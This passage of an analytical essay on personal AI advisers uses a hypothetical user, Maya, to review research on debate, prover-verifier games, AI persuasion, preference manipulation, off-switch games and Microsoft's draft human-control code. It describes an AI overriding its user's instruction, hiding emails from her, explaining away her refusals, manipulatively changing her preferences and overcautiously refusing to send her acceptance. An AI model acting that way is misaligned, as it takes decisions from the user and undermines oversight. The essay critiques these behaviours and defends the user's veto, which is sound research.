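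*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld list 29 earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed checking, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three others, but there people and AI together also did better without explanations. In the remaining 21, they did not do better. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, so the list is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

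Another, newer study by Cohen and colleagues fits the thesis fairly well. They gave 80 people LSAT questions and an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 72.5%, higher than the AI itself. People who read the explanations also correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. Everything needed to solve a logic question is on the page, so readers can check each step of an argument against the passage.

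The same study tested the expert-written explanations from Bansal's experiment, and people who read those scored only 55.5%. This may be because Bansal's team deliberately wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same tone as those for right ones. When a model tries to defend its own wrong answer, the error may be easier to see. But each group had only 20 people, and even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

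Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, whether the person can verify the answer from an explanation matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. An AI could guess the right exit and work out a route afterwards, and the route would still prove that the exit was right. The man with the soup can read the recipe, so he doesn't need to know how the AI came to mention prawns. Faithfulness matters more when the user can't check the conclusion, because she can only judge the reasons the AI gives, which may not be the real ones.

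### What Maya could verify

Fok and Weld acknowledge that some questions have no answer anyone can verify, and whether Maya would decline after a month's reflection looks like one of them. The AI could still describe how she would reach that decision. She would first remember how lonely she was after the last move, then have a long talk with her father, and by the third week the salary would seem less important. But Maya can't check these steps the way she could check a highlighted route against the walls of a maze. Each step is another prediction about her, and a false one may sound as natural as a true one.

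The AI is claiming that one outcome is more likely than another, so even a believable route to one of them wouldn't be enough. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. They expect that showing people the route to one exit wouldn't help much, but showing them the shortest route to each would. Similarly, Maya would need the most plausible story in which she accepts and the most plausible one in which she declines. She could then compare them, although neither would be proof.

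Maya can verify some parts of the claim. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes getting people to consider the evidence for themselves from helping them understand the AI and how reliable it is. Maya can consider the evidence in her old messages for herself, because she remembers what she meant by them.

The AI could also give her part of its forecast to check soon. If it expects the appeal of the salary to fade within a week, she can write down how much the money matters to her tonight and again next Friday. If the forecast for the first week is wrong, she has good reason to doubt the forecast for the month, while a correct one would mildly support it.

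Experimenters usually measure overreliance by counting how often people accept wrong answers. This doesn't work for the forecast as a whole, because they can't tell whether it is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. If two loan applicants look identical and only one later defaults, a banker who followed the same advice for both acted equally sensibly each time. This standard suits Maya's decision better, since she may never learn what she would have wanted. But she would have to rely on the AI's track record to apply it, because an explanation she can't check gives her little reason to expect the AI to be right.

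### Debate and solutions that are easy to check

AI safety researchers have a related problem, which is how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to do this. Two models argue for opposite answers, a less capable judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that convinced the judge. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, because an opponent only needs to point out one weak step, which the judge can check without following the whole argument.

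Suppose one model's argument is that Maya has regretted her last move for two years, and the other's rebuttal is that 40 of her 46 unhappy messages come from the same three weeks. Maya can check the dates on those messages, which is much less work than reading two years of correspondence.

Debate has worked well in experiments of this kind. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debating models could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker language models as judges and found mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no text the judge couldn't see.

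Another method, the prover–verifier game, trains a model (the prover) to write solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., OpenAI, 2024) tested it on school mathematics. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the game repeated. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore produces a prover whose solutions are easier to check and also one that is good at hiding mistakes, so it matters which one a company gives to users.

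Both methods could help Maya with facts about her messages, the firm or the cost of care, but they help much less with what she would want on reflection. The prover–verifier game needs an answer key to tell the helpful role from the sneaky one, and nobody has such a key for Maya's reflective wishes. If a company used her approval instead, it would reward both roles for writing text that she accepts.

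Debate also helps less when the disagreement is about values. Two honest debaters could agree about every message Maya has sent and still disagree about whether a year with her sick father matters more than her career. Her verdict would then be a decision about her own life, with no hidden fact to check it against, and she would have made it after listening to two models trained to persuade her.

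### An explanation that makes itself true

Reading an explanation may change what Maya wants, whereas the exit of a maze stays where it is whatever people believe. If the AI tells her, warmly and in detail, that she would rather stay near her father, she may come to want that. The forecast will then look correct, even if she would have taken the job had the AI said nothing.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. A person's state of mind at each moment, θ, determines how she scores what the AI does, and the AI's actions can change θ. To define influence, they compare the AI's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) with a policy π₀ of doing nothing. The AI influences the person if

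P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

or, in words, if her state of mind is likely to develop differently with the AI than without it. The definition includes good influence as well as bad. By telling the man about the prawns, an AI would influence him, and he would be grateful.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system simply adds up his scores, it gets the highest total over three or more steps by converting him, even without a goal of manipulating him.

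Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find a weakness in each. Counting only the final preferences leaves the AI most free to change them, as with Bob, who ends up delighted with his conspiracy theories. This is a problem for Forethought's target of later endorsement, because a system could reach it by changing users until they endorse whatever it did. Counting only the initial preferences avoids that, but it can lock people into opinions they would have had good reason to abandon.

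Maya's AI is closest to a third approach, which scores everything by one "privileged" set of preferences. The paper's examples include Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Somebody has to choose that set, and an AI that serves it can still push the person's actual preferences away from it. For instance, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If an AI served this ambition by encouraging him, he would become a poet and hate it.

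The paper also proposes a more cautious rule, under which the AI's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards the person would hold in every state of mind they could reach. Asking the firm about remote work might pass, since a Maya who wants the job and a Maya who wants to stay could both be glad of the answer. Talking her into declining would fail, because the Maya who wants the job would object. The rule can be very restrictive, and in some of the paper's examples only doing nothing passes, but that strictness seems about right for unrequested persuasion.

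### How persuasive conversational AI is

This matters more because AI can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and, in the average condition, moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Maya might therefore be wise to ask for a short written note before chatting, although she can't question a note.

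Giving the models information about the person added less than half a point on average. That offers Maya little reassurance, because the models were given at most a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. A personal AI can draw on more intimate information, such as which memories make its user cry. The experiments also concerned public policy, which most people know less about than their own families.

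Of the strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the facts were often less accurate. A 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. The errors probably weren't what persuaded people, since telling one model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. It seems that when a model makes more claims, it persuades more people and also makes more mistakes. An explanation of Maya's recommendation full of dates and figures may look like the most open kind, but it could also be more persuasive and less accurate.

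Even practised human persuaders seem to be less persuasive than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially held the opposing view, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting its position, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

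Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Limiting the length and pace of replies would therefore be a sensible protection for Maya when her AI argues with her, though the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

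Outside the laboratory, people often ask for this kind of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025 by the risk that they would lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were much more common in personal matters, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of these outcomes.

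In the worst conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or told users to leave, and users accepted this without working out what they valued. Other users had Claude write messages to their partners and relatives, sent them, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true figure is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

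User ratings are a poor defence. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average only when there were signs that the user's actions or value judgements had already been harmed. If a company trained Maya's AI on how she felt straight after each conversation, it might reward the AI for making decisions for her. That isn't certain, because one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour on a set of test prompts.

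### Telling explanation from persuasion

Anything useful the AI tells Maya will influence her, so she needs to know whether it changed her mind with something relevant to the decision. One test is whether an equally fluent case for the opposite action would have been just as persuasive. A developer could run this test on volunteers considering similar offers. Suppose 50% of those who read nothing plan to decline, compared with 70% of those who read a case for declining and 30% of those who read a case for accepting. Each case moves people by 20 points, so Maya could infer almost nothing about whether the AI's explanation was right from the fact that it convinced her. If the case for accepting hardly moved anyone, the content of the case for declining would probably be part of the reason it persuaded people.

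The comparison is fair only if both texts draw on the same records, are equally long, and have been fact-checked. A separate model should write the opposing case, because the first could make its own case look stronger by writing a weak one. Even then, the test can mislead in both directions. When a decision is finely balanced, a sensible person may find both texts persuasive because there are good reasons on both sides. And if most people already believe that a good daughter stays near her father, the case for declining will be more persuasive for that reason, whatever Maya herself would want. She can run a rougher version of the test alone by reading both cases side by side before she discusses either with the AI.

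Another test is whether agreement lasts. Maya could write down her view straight after the conversation, leave the subject alone for two weeks, and write it down again. If her wish to stay had disappeared by then, the conversation had probably only affected her mood. Lasting agreement would be only modest evidence that the AI had explained something, because the effects of persuasion can last too. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was told only to persuade people of whichever side it was assigned, and 36–42% of its effect on their opinions remained a month later.

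Agreement can also fade simply because someone forgets a good argument. The delay has to come before the action, since people get used to what they have chosen. If the AI keeps bringing up her father during the two weeks, her second answer measures the effect of repeated persuasion.

Another test is whether the AI could tell Maya how it was influencing her without losing the effect. If it said "I mentioned the recipe because it lists prawns", the point would be just as persuasive. If it said "I described your father eating alone because that moves you more than the train timetable does", she might be angry, and she would be right to look at the timetable again. A company could apply this test before release by showing users the reason for each choice of wording and measuring how many change their minds.

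Some bad influence would still work after the AI disclosed it. An AI could tell Maya that it was about to give her 25 facts in favour of staying, and the sheer number might still sway her. Some harmless influence would fail the test, such as a little flattery that gives a nervous person the courage to make a phone call she has already decided to make. The test also assumes that the AI describes its own methods accurately, but models often leave out what influenced them.

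## What should the AI do when the user says no?

Maya has read the case for staying and the case for leaving, and has thought about both overnight. She still tells the AI to accept the job, and the AI still predicts that she would decline after a month. The AI could send the acceptance, send a refusal, or do nothing. Doing nothing would have the same result as a refusal, because the offer will expire if nobody replies.

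### Three explanations for a refusal

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) considers AI advisers that help people live better by their own standards. Using interviews, questionnaires and perhaps data about the user's online behaviour, the adviser would build two models: a "digital duplicate" of the user as she is, and a model of her aspirational self, the person she wishes she were. It would then give whatever answer it predicted would narrow the gap between them. In Lang's example, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish her host has offered. If her aspirational self is a strict vegetarian, the adviser would lean towards no.

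Maya's AI appeals to a slightly different self. She can say today who she would like to become, whereas what she would want after a month is a forecast, and it may include changes she doesn't hope for. But both designs compare the actual user with a second version of her, and she may not recognise herself in it. Lang gives three possible explanations when that happens, and all of them could apply to Maya:

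- **The model is wrong.** Maya never minded moving. The AI mistook her complaints about a damp flat for regret.
- **She has changed.** A year ago she would have wanted to stay, but since then her father has asked her to stop putting her life on hold for him.
- **She is giving way to temptation, or doesn't know herself.** The AI's picture is accurate, but the salary has led her to disown something she still cares about.

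Lang uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the difficulty of deciding which version of the user an AI should follow. An AI that "drops anchor" sticks to the values the user started with, and may hold her to values she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever she says she values now, and may help her excuse every lapse.

Lang thinks the first two explanations are fairly easy to tell apart if the user is truthful and knows herself. "I never cared about that" suggests that the AI's model of her was wrong, while "I no longer care about that" suggests a real change. But someone who is giving way to temptation will also say one of these two things.

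Lang borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Some conflicts arise only because circumstances prevent a person from having both things she wants. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but loving one doesn't count against loving the other. In other conflicts, the desires oppose each other directly. An aspiring vegetarian believes the taste of meat shouldn't count at all, but it tempts her anyway. On Lang's reading of Callard, weakness of will occurs only in conflicts like the vegetarian's, so an adviser can rule it out in conflicts like the visitor's.

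This test favours Maya. She can love her father and still want a more demanding job, and she has to choose only because the two are four hours apart. If that is the whole conflict, the AI can't attribute her refusal to weakness of will. The AI would have a better case if she had resolved to stop chasing status and the job attracted her mainly because of its title. But it would need evidence that she had made that resolution, and messages about missing her father don't show that.

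Lang says the AI should, by default, support the values a user has endorsed after deliberation. He makes this only a default because a desire the user hasn't yet endorsed may be the start of a better outlook. He mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. An AI with an accurate model of Huck's considered values might have advised him to turn Jim in.

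### May an AI demand reasons from the person it represents?

Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which the user and the AI both give reasons. It has three standards. The first is consistency, which lets the AI expect Maya to value what she valued last month unless something has changed. The second is mutual justification. If the AI doubts what she says about herself, it must explain why, in a way that accurately reflects how it works, and she should be able to explain herself too. The third is a burden of proof that rises when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated.

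The AI might ask Maya what she felt when it advised her to decline, whether she has found other commitments too demanding and kept them anyway, and what makes this one different. Lang says that if her answers don't settle the matter, the AI should leave its models as they are and wait for more evidence.

Maya could object that the AI works for her. A seller who tells an estate agent to take a house off the market doesn't owe the agent an explanation. Lang partly answers this objection by asking the user to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the values themselves. He admits that explaining why she dropped an old value may turn into a defence of the new one. He also says the AI shouldn't veto or coerce the user. The most it can do is refuse to revise its models.

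That restriction answers the objection, provided that developers separate what the AI believes about Maya from what it does for her. It can tell her, "I still think you'd decline after a month, but I've sent the acceptance." If it held the message back until she justified her choice to its satisfaction, the burden of proof would give it a veto over her decision.

Even as a rule for updating a model, the burden of proof favours users who are good at arguing. It also disadvantages people who change their minds abruptly, and many important changes are abrupt. A woman who decides one evening to leave a controlling husband may have praised him in her messages for years, and may be able to say only that she has had enough. By Lang's standard, the AI should ask for more justification from her than from someone who is gradually losing interest in golf.

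Emotions may not help the AI much either. Lang suggests that feeling that one has betrayed one's integrity is evidence of weakness of will, while feeling estranged from an old value is evidence of real change. He accepts that these feelings can mislead. Maya would probably feel guilty about leaving her father even if leaving were right for her.

An AI can still ask a question without making its help depend on the answer. A friend might ask Maya, "Has something changed since March?", and she might realise that nothing has. The AI can also reasonably check that the instruction came from her and not from someone who picked up her phone, and that she has seen the contract's line about weekends.

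### What a veto is worth

One argument for a veto appeals only to results. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but is unsure of the action's value to a human, *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Waiting therefore keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so on average it is never worse than either other choice. If the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better. This holds even when the robot is very confident that the action is good, although it then gains less by waiting.

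Suppose declining the job has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to Maya and a 0.3 probability of being worth −20. If the AI declines at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. If Maya had a veto and perfect information, she would block the bad outcome, and the expected value would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7. The veto would add six points of expected value, even though the AI was more likely to be right than wrong.

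Maya doesn't have perfect information. If she judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, the value is

7*q* − 6(1 − *q*)

because she lets through a good action with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*. This is greater than +1 only when *q* is above 7/13, or about 0.54:

| How often Maya judges correctly | Value with her veto | Value if the AI acts at once |
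|---|---|---|
| **100%** | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| **80%** | +4.4 | +1.0 |
| **50%** | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| **40%** | −0.8 | +1.0 |

The threshold is low, but a user who can't follow the AI's reasoning may fall below it. If she can only guess, the expected result is slightly worse with her veto than without it. A misleading explanation could push her accuracy below 50%.

The value also depends on which mistakes the user makes. In this example, a user who approves everything is right 70% of the time, well above the threshold, but the value is only +1 because she never stops a bad action. A cautious user who blocks every bad action and half the good ones is right only 65% of the time, but the value is +3.5. A developer who wants to know whether a veto protects people should measure how often users stop bad actions separately from how often they approve good ones.

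The more confident the AI is, the more often Maya must be right for her veto to improve the AI's expected result. If the probability of the good outcome were 0.9, acting at once would be worth +7, and her veto would improve on that only if she were right more than 82% of the time. An overconfident AI would therefore bypass her when it shouldn't. Suppose it believes the probability is 0.9 when it is really 0.7, and Maya is right 70% of the time. The AI will calculate that asking her is worth 5.7 and acting at once is worth 7, when asking is really worth 3.1 and acting at once is worth 1. This is a good reason not to let the AI decide case by case whether Maya gets a veto.

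Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have an off switch, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. For less extreme cases, they assume that people's mistakes mostly happen when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error. The original assumption seems doubtful for Maya, who has bought hundreds of train tickets but has had very little practice deciding whether to leave a sick parent.

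The argument also depends on the robot treating a human's decision to stop it as evidence that the action is bad. A person pressing the switch usually gives the robot information about the action, unlike a power cut caused by lightning.

An AI that works from idealised preferences can lose this source of evidence. Maya's AI has already predicted that she would say no tonight and change her mind later, so her refusal gives it little reason to reconsider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a robot treats the human's choice as unrelated to the value of the action, it never does better by waiting for that choice than by choosing for itself. An AI that explains away every refusal in advance would be in the same position. Its incentives would no longer protect Maya's veto, so the developer would have to guarantee it another way, such as by making the AI unable to send the message without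 her.

### What blind obedience would cost

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that robots should sometimes disobey. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the human wants, then acts on that estimate. Following every order is the best policy only if the human never makes mistakes. If she sometimes gives mistaken orders and the second robot's model of her is sound, that robot does better on average.

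They call the extra value the "autonomy advantage", and a robot can gain it only by sometimes disobeying. When the human makes more mistakes, the advantage is eventually larger but takes longer to appear, because her orders reveal less about what she wants. This is a problem for a personal AI, because it would take longest to understand the users who might gain most from being overruled.

The results change when the robot's model of the human is wrong. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and she may be better off with one that simply follows orders. For example, Maya's AI might track salary, working hours and distance from her father, but not her wish to prove that she can manage alone. Her instruction would then look like a mistake to the AI, because it can't explain the instruction in terms of salary, hours or distance. If the model instead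 includes irrelevant factors, the robot errs towards obedience.

Milli and colleagues prove that the second kind of robot will never follow an order if no set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. They also suggest a check for robots that estimate preferences by finding the ones that make the human's orders most likely. Such a robot should nearly always obey her first order. If it finds that it wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. Similarly, if Maya's AI can't describe any sensible version of her who would give this instruction, it should suspect that its model of her is wrong before concluding that she is mistaken.

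They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The case for disobedience is even weaker for a personal AI, because it can ask questions and the robot in this model can't. If Maya orders a 6 a.m. flight and has regretted the last three, her AI can say so before booking. That would probably give her most of the benefit of being disobeyed, and she would still get the early flight if she had a reason for it.

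### An argument that doesn't depend on accuracy

If Maya's veto rested only on the calculation, she would lose it whenever her accuracy fell below the threshold, and the threshold would rise as AI improved. The argument from autonomy gives her a veto whatever the value of *q*. The choice is about her own life and she will live with the result, so it is hers to make even if she makes it badly. People marry, change religion and quit jobs against excellent advice without first having to show that they usually choose well.

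Lang, like Carlsmith, thinks that some choices have to be made rather than discovered. He agrees with the philosopher Matthieu Queloz that AI can help people bear the burden of making decisions but "cannot, and should not, relieve us of it".

Lang also thinks that nobody can coherently use personalisation to submit to a dictatorial assistant, because an assistant that disregarded the user's own perspective would no longer be personalised to her. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery. He applies the argument even to someone who believes there are objective facts about value and that the AI knows them better than she does. The argument rules out permanent submission, but it needn't rule out handing over single decisions. Maya could sensibly tell her AI to choose a restaurant, or even a pension fund, as long as she could take the decision back.

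One reply to the argument from autonomy is that it only adds another number to the calculation. If being bypassed counts as a loss of five points for Maya, acting at once is worth −4 instead of +1, and her veto is better whenever *q* is above about 0.15. So someone who treats autonomy as one good among others will still want her to have the veto in nearly every realistic case. The two views differ when the stakes are enormous. If the AI were almost certain that a decision would kill her, overruling her would score higher, but a strict defender of autonomy would let the AI plead with her and not stop her.

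Autonomy requires that a person be able to make the decision. The toddler can't understand what stopping the car would mean, but Maya understands the salary, the distance and her father's illness. She may not be able to follow a prediction built from a thousand weak cues, but that isn't evidence that she can't make the decision. If she seemed delirious, or someone seemed to be forcing her to accept, the AI could reasonably pause and contact a person she had named in advance. But the company mustn't let it treat her disagreement as a sign that she is unable to decide.

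The argument also doesn't oblige the AI to do whatever Maya says. If she asked it to invent a qualification for her new employer, it could decline, and she would remain free to write the lie herself. But if it turned the job down in her name, it would take the choice away from her.

### Approval, delay, reversal and earlier promises

A user can say no at different times, and the timing affects what can go wrong. Asking for approval beforehand gives Maya the most control, because nothing happens until she agrees, but it also uses up her attention. If the AI asks her to approve forty things a day, she will probably start clicking "yes" without reading and become the user in the calculation who never stops anything.

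The same calculation suggests when the AI should ask for approval. If Maya can easily undo an action, so that she loses 2 points from a bad outcome instead of 20, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = +6.4. Even a perfect veto would raise that only to +7, and the interruption might outweigh the 0.6 points she would gain. The AI could therefore move a dentist's appointment first and tell her afterwards, but it should always ask before replying to a job offer.

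An action can't always be reversed afterwards. The dentist can probably restore the appointment, but the company may offer the job to somebody else within an hour of receiving Maya's refusal. Undoing something is also an action itself. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that one of Microsoft's tests for its own models checks whether a system can stop a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. Someone who stops a transfer halfway may want to keep what has already arrived, so "stop" and "undo" should be separate commands.

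With a delay, the AI announces what it intends to do and goes ahead after, for example, 24 hours unless the user objects. This takes less effort from her than approving the action would, and it gives a mood time to pass. But it treats silence as consent, and she may be silent because she is ill, on a plane, or tired of notifications. A delay is suitable for renewing an insurance policy that she can still cancel, but not for declining a job, since a single missed message would settle where she lives. If the AI does use a delay, her silence should lead to whichever outcome is easier to reverse.

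The fourth arrangement is a restriction that the user set earlier. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise asks others to hold her to her present decision when she later demands something else. Maya might have told her AI in January, "Never let me accept a job on the day I get the offer." If she gets an offer on Tuesday afternoon and tells the AI to accept it that evening, the AI would have good grounds to wait until Wednesday.

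If Maya had asked her AI in advance to restrain her, an arrangement known as a Ulysses contract, it would have the strongest basis an AI could have for resisting her present instruction. She would have chosen the restriction herself, which is quite different from the AI predicting that she would approve of it. Her actual AI has only her regret over an earlier move, and regretting something isn't the same as asking anyone to prevent it next time. An AI that inferred Ulysses contracts from old messages could find one to fit almost any situation.

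A good contract of this kind would have a trigger that Maya can check, such as a date or a sum of money. "Stop me when I'm not thinking clearly" would leave the AI to decide when she is thinking clearly, and it might conclude that she isn't whenever she disagrees with it. She also needs to be able to cancel the contract, since it may not suit events she didn't foresee, but it won't restrain her if she can cancel it instantly. Cancellation could take effect after a day, or at once if her sister agrees. If the company wants an answer by midnight, the AI should tell her that waiting until Wednesday means losing the job, and let her decide whether the rule was meant for that situation.

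Whichever arrangement Maya uses, her refusal has to last. If she has a 10% chance of approving a bad action each time the AI proposes it, and her answers are independent, she has about a 52% chance of approving it at least once in seven proposals (1 − 0.9⁷). The AI should raise a rejected proposal again only if it has new information, and it should say what that information is.

### Yudkowsky's Last Judge

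In his essay on extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky considers a veto over an AI that would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Before starting the AI, its programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. This person would look at the predicted outcome and answer with a single bit, 1 to let the AI run or 0 to stop it.

Yudkowsky isn't sure that a Last Judge is a good idea, and asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to that. He is certain that something about humanity's future would horrify people today, because things will get better. A Last Judge might therefore reject a good future out of shock. In the veto calculation, the judge's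 *q* could be low for the outcomes that differ most from the present.

But he doesn't want anyone to trust the AI blindly either. His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. He leaves the question of whether the project needs a Last Judge to a future theory of AI, and warns that setting one up safely would be hard.

The judge gets only one bit, a yes or no, because anyone who could adjust the outcome would be imposing personal tastes on everybody else. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Repeated use can turn an off switch into a steering wheel, since a judge who keeps rejecting futures will eventually get a favourite. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3), and thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen.

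Unlike the Last Judge, Maya would be steering only her own life, so nobody else has grounds to complain that she is biased towards her own tastes if she rejects sixteen plans and rewrites the seventeenth. A personal AI that let her answer only "yes" or "no" would give her less control than she is entitled to. She should also be able to say, "Accept, but ask for a start date in March."

The idea of judging an outcome without following the reasoning behind it does carry over to Maya's case. The AI could describe an ordinary week in each city, including the commute, the rent and the hours she would spend with her father, and she could react to that. Her reaction might be like that of a visitor from 1800 watching television, and she might reject a life she would have grown to love. Yudkowsky took that possibility seriously for humanity because one person's mistake could deprive everyone else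 of a good future, but if Maya makes the same mistake, most of the harm falls on her.

His design also includes a rule for uncertainty that a personal AI could copy. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down in an orderly way. If Maya's predicted answer depends on where she spends the month, her AI should tell her that it can't predict what she would want, and then do as she asks rather than act on the more likely answer.

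### What Microsoft's draft code would require

Some developers write down how they want their models to respond when people try to stop them. Microsoft published a first draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes its main provisions. Microsoft hadn't yet trained any models on the code. It invited comments for six weeks and planned to publish a revised version by the end of the year, which would guide development from 2027.

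The draft requires models to respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must stay within their authorised scope, initiate no goals of their own, and stop work when their authorisation expires. Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) adds that a model may not make it harder for a person to pause, redirect, cancel or end a task. An autonomous system needs an agreed end point and can't restart after reaching it without new permission. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if finishing it would mean breaking the code.

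These rules seem to forbid Maya's AI from declining the job based on a forecast. The draft limits models to what the user or operator has authorised. A defender of the AI might say it is only pursuing the goals Maya would have in a month, but she hasn't authorised it to act on those goals.

In Microsoft's scheme, though, the code itself takes priority, followed by the policies of the operator (the business that runs the model) and then the user's instructions. The business behind Maya's AI could therefore set policies that she can't change, perhaps including how often the AI brings up advice she has rejected. The business couldn't override the code's requirements on human control, so she should always be able to stop a task, but she might have less power to stop the AI from trying to persuade her.

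Microsoft also left open whether an AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company wanted the public's views on both questions (*Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*). They matter to Maya on the evening of the offer, when she is excited and worried about her father.

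InfoCom describes tests for 15 basic behaviours, including support for human autonomy, and Microsoft acknowledges that these behaviours can conflict. One scenario tests whether the model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for the user. A model that passed wouldn't turn the job down for Maya. It might also refuse to send her acceptance, depending on how Microsoft interprets "carry out". That would be overcautious once she has clearly decided, but if the AI tells her at once that it won't send the email, she can send it herself before the offer lapses.

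## How can a user challenge the model itself?

Suppose Maya overrules the AI and it accepts the job for her. Its profile of her still contains the entry "regretted her last move", although she regretted only her damp flat. When she looks for somewhere to live in the new city, the AI shows her only short lets because it expects her to come home within a year. It has also been hiding emails from recruiters in other cities since the spring. She can't veto these decisions because she never sees the flats and emails that the AI leaves out, so she needs a way to correct the entry that causes it to leave them out.

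Researchers call this kind of challenge contestation. A user disputes the grounds for a recommendation, including the system's model of the user, and this can lead to a correction.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" as shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun. They contrast contestability with recourse, which tells someone how to get a different result next time. Through recourse, a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview.

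Recourse assumes that the original decision is correct. Maya's AI offers recourse when it tells her that she would accept the job if she could work from home three days a week, because it identifies what to change about the job without revising its forecast. If she replies that the forecast is wrong, she is contesting it.

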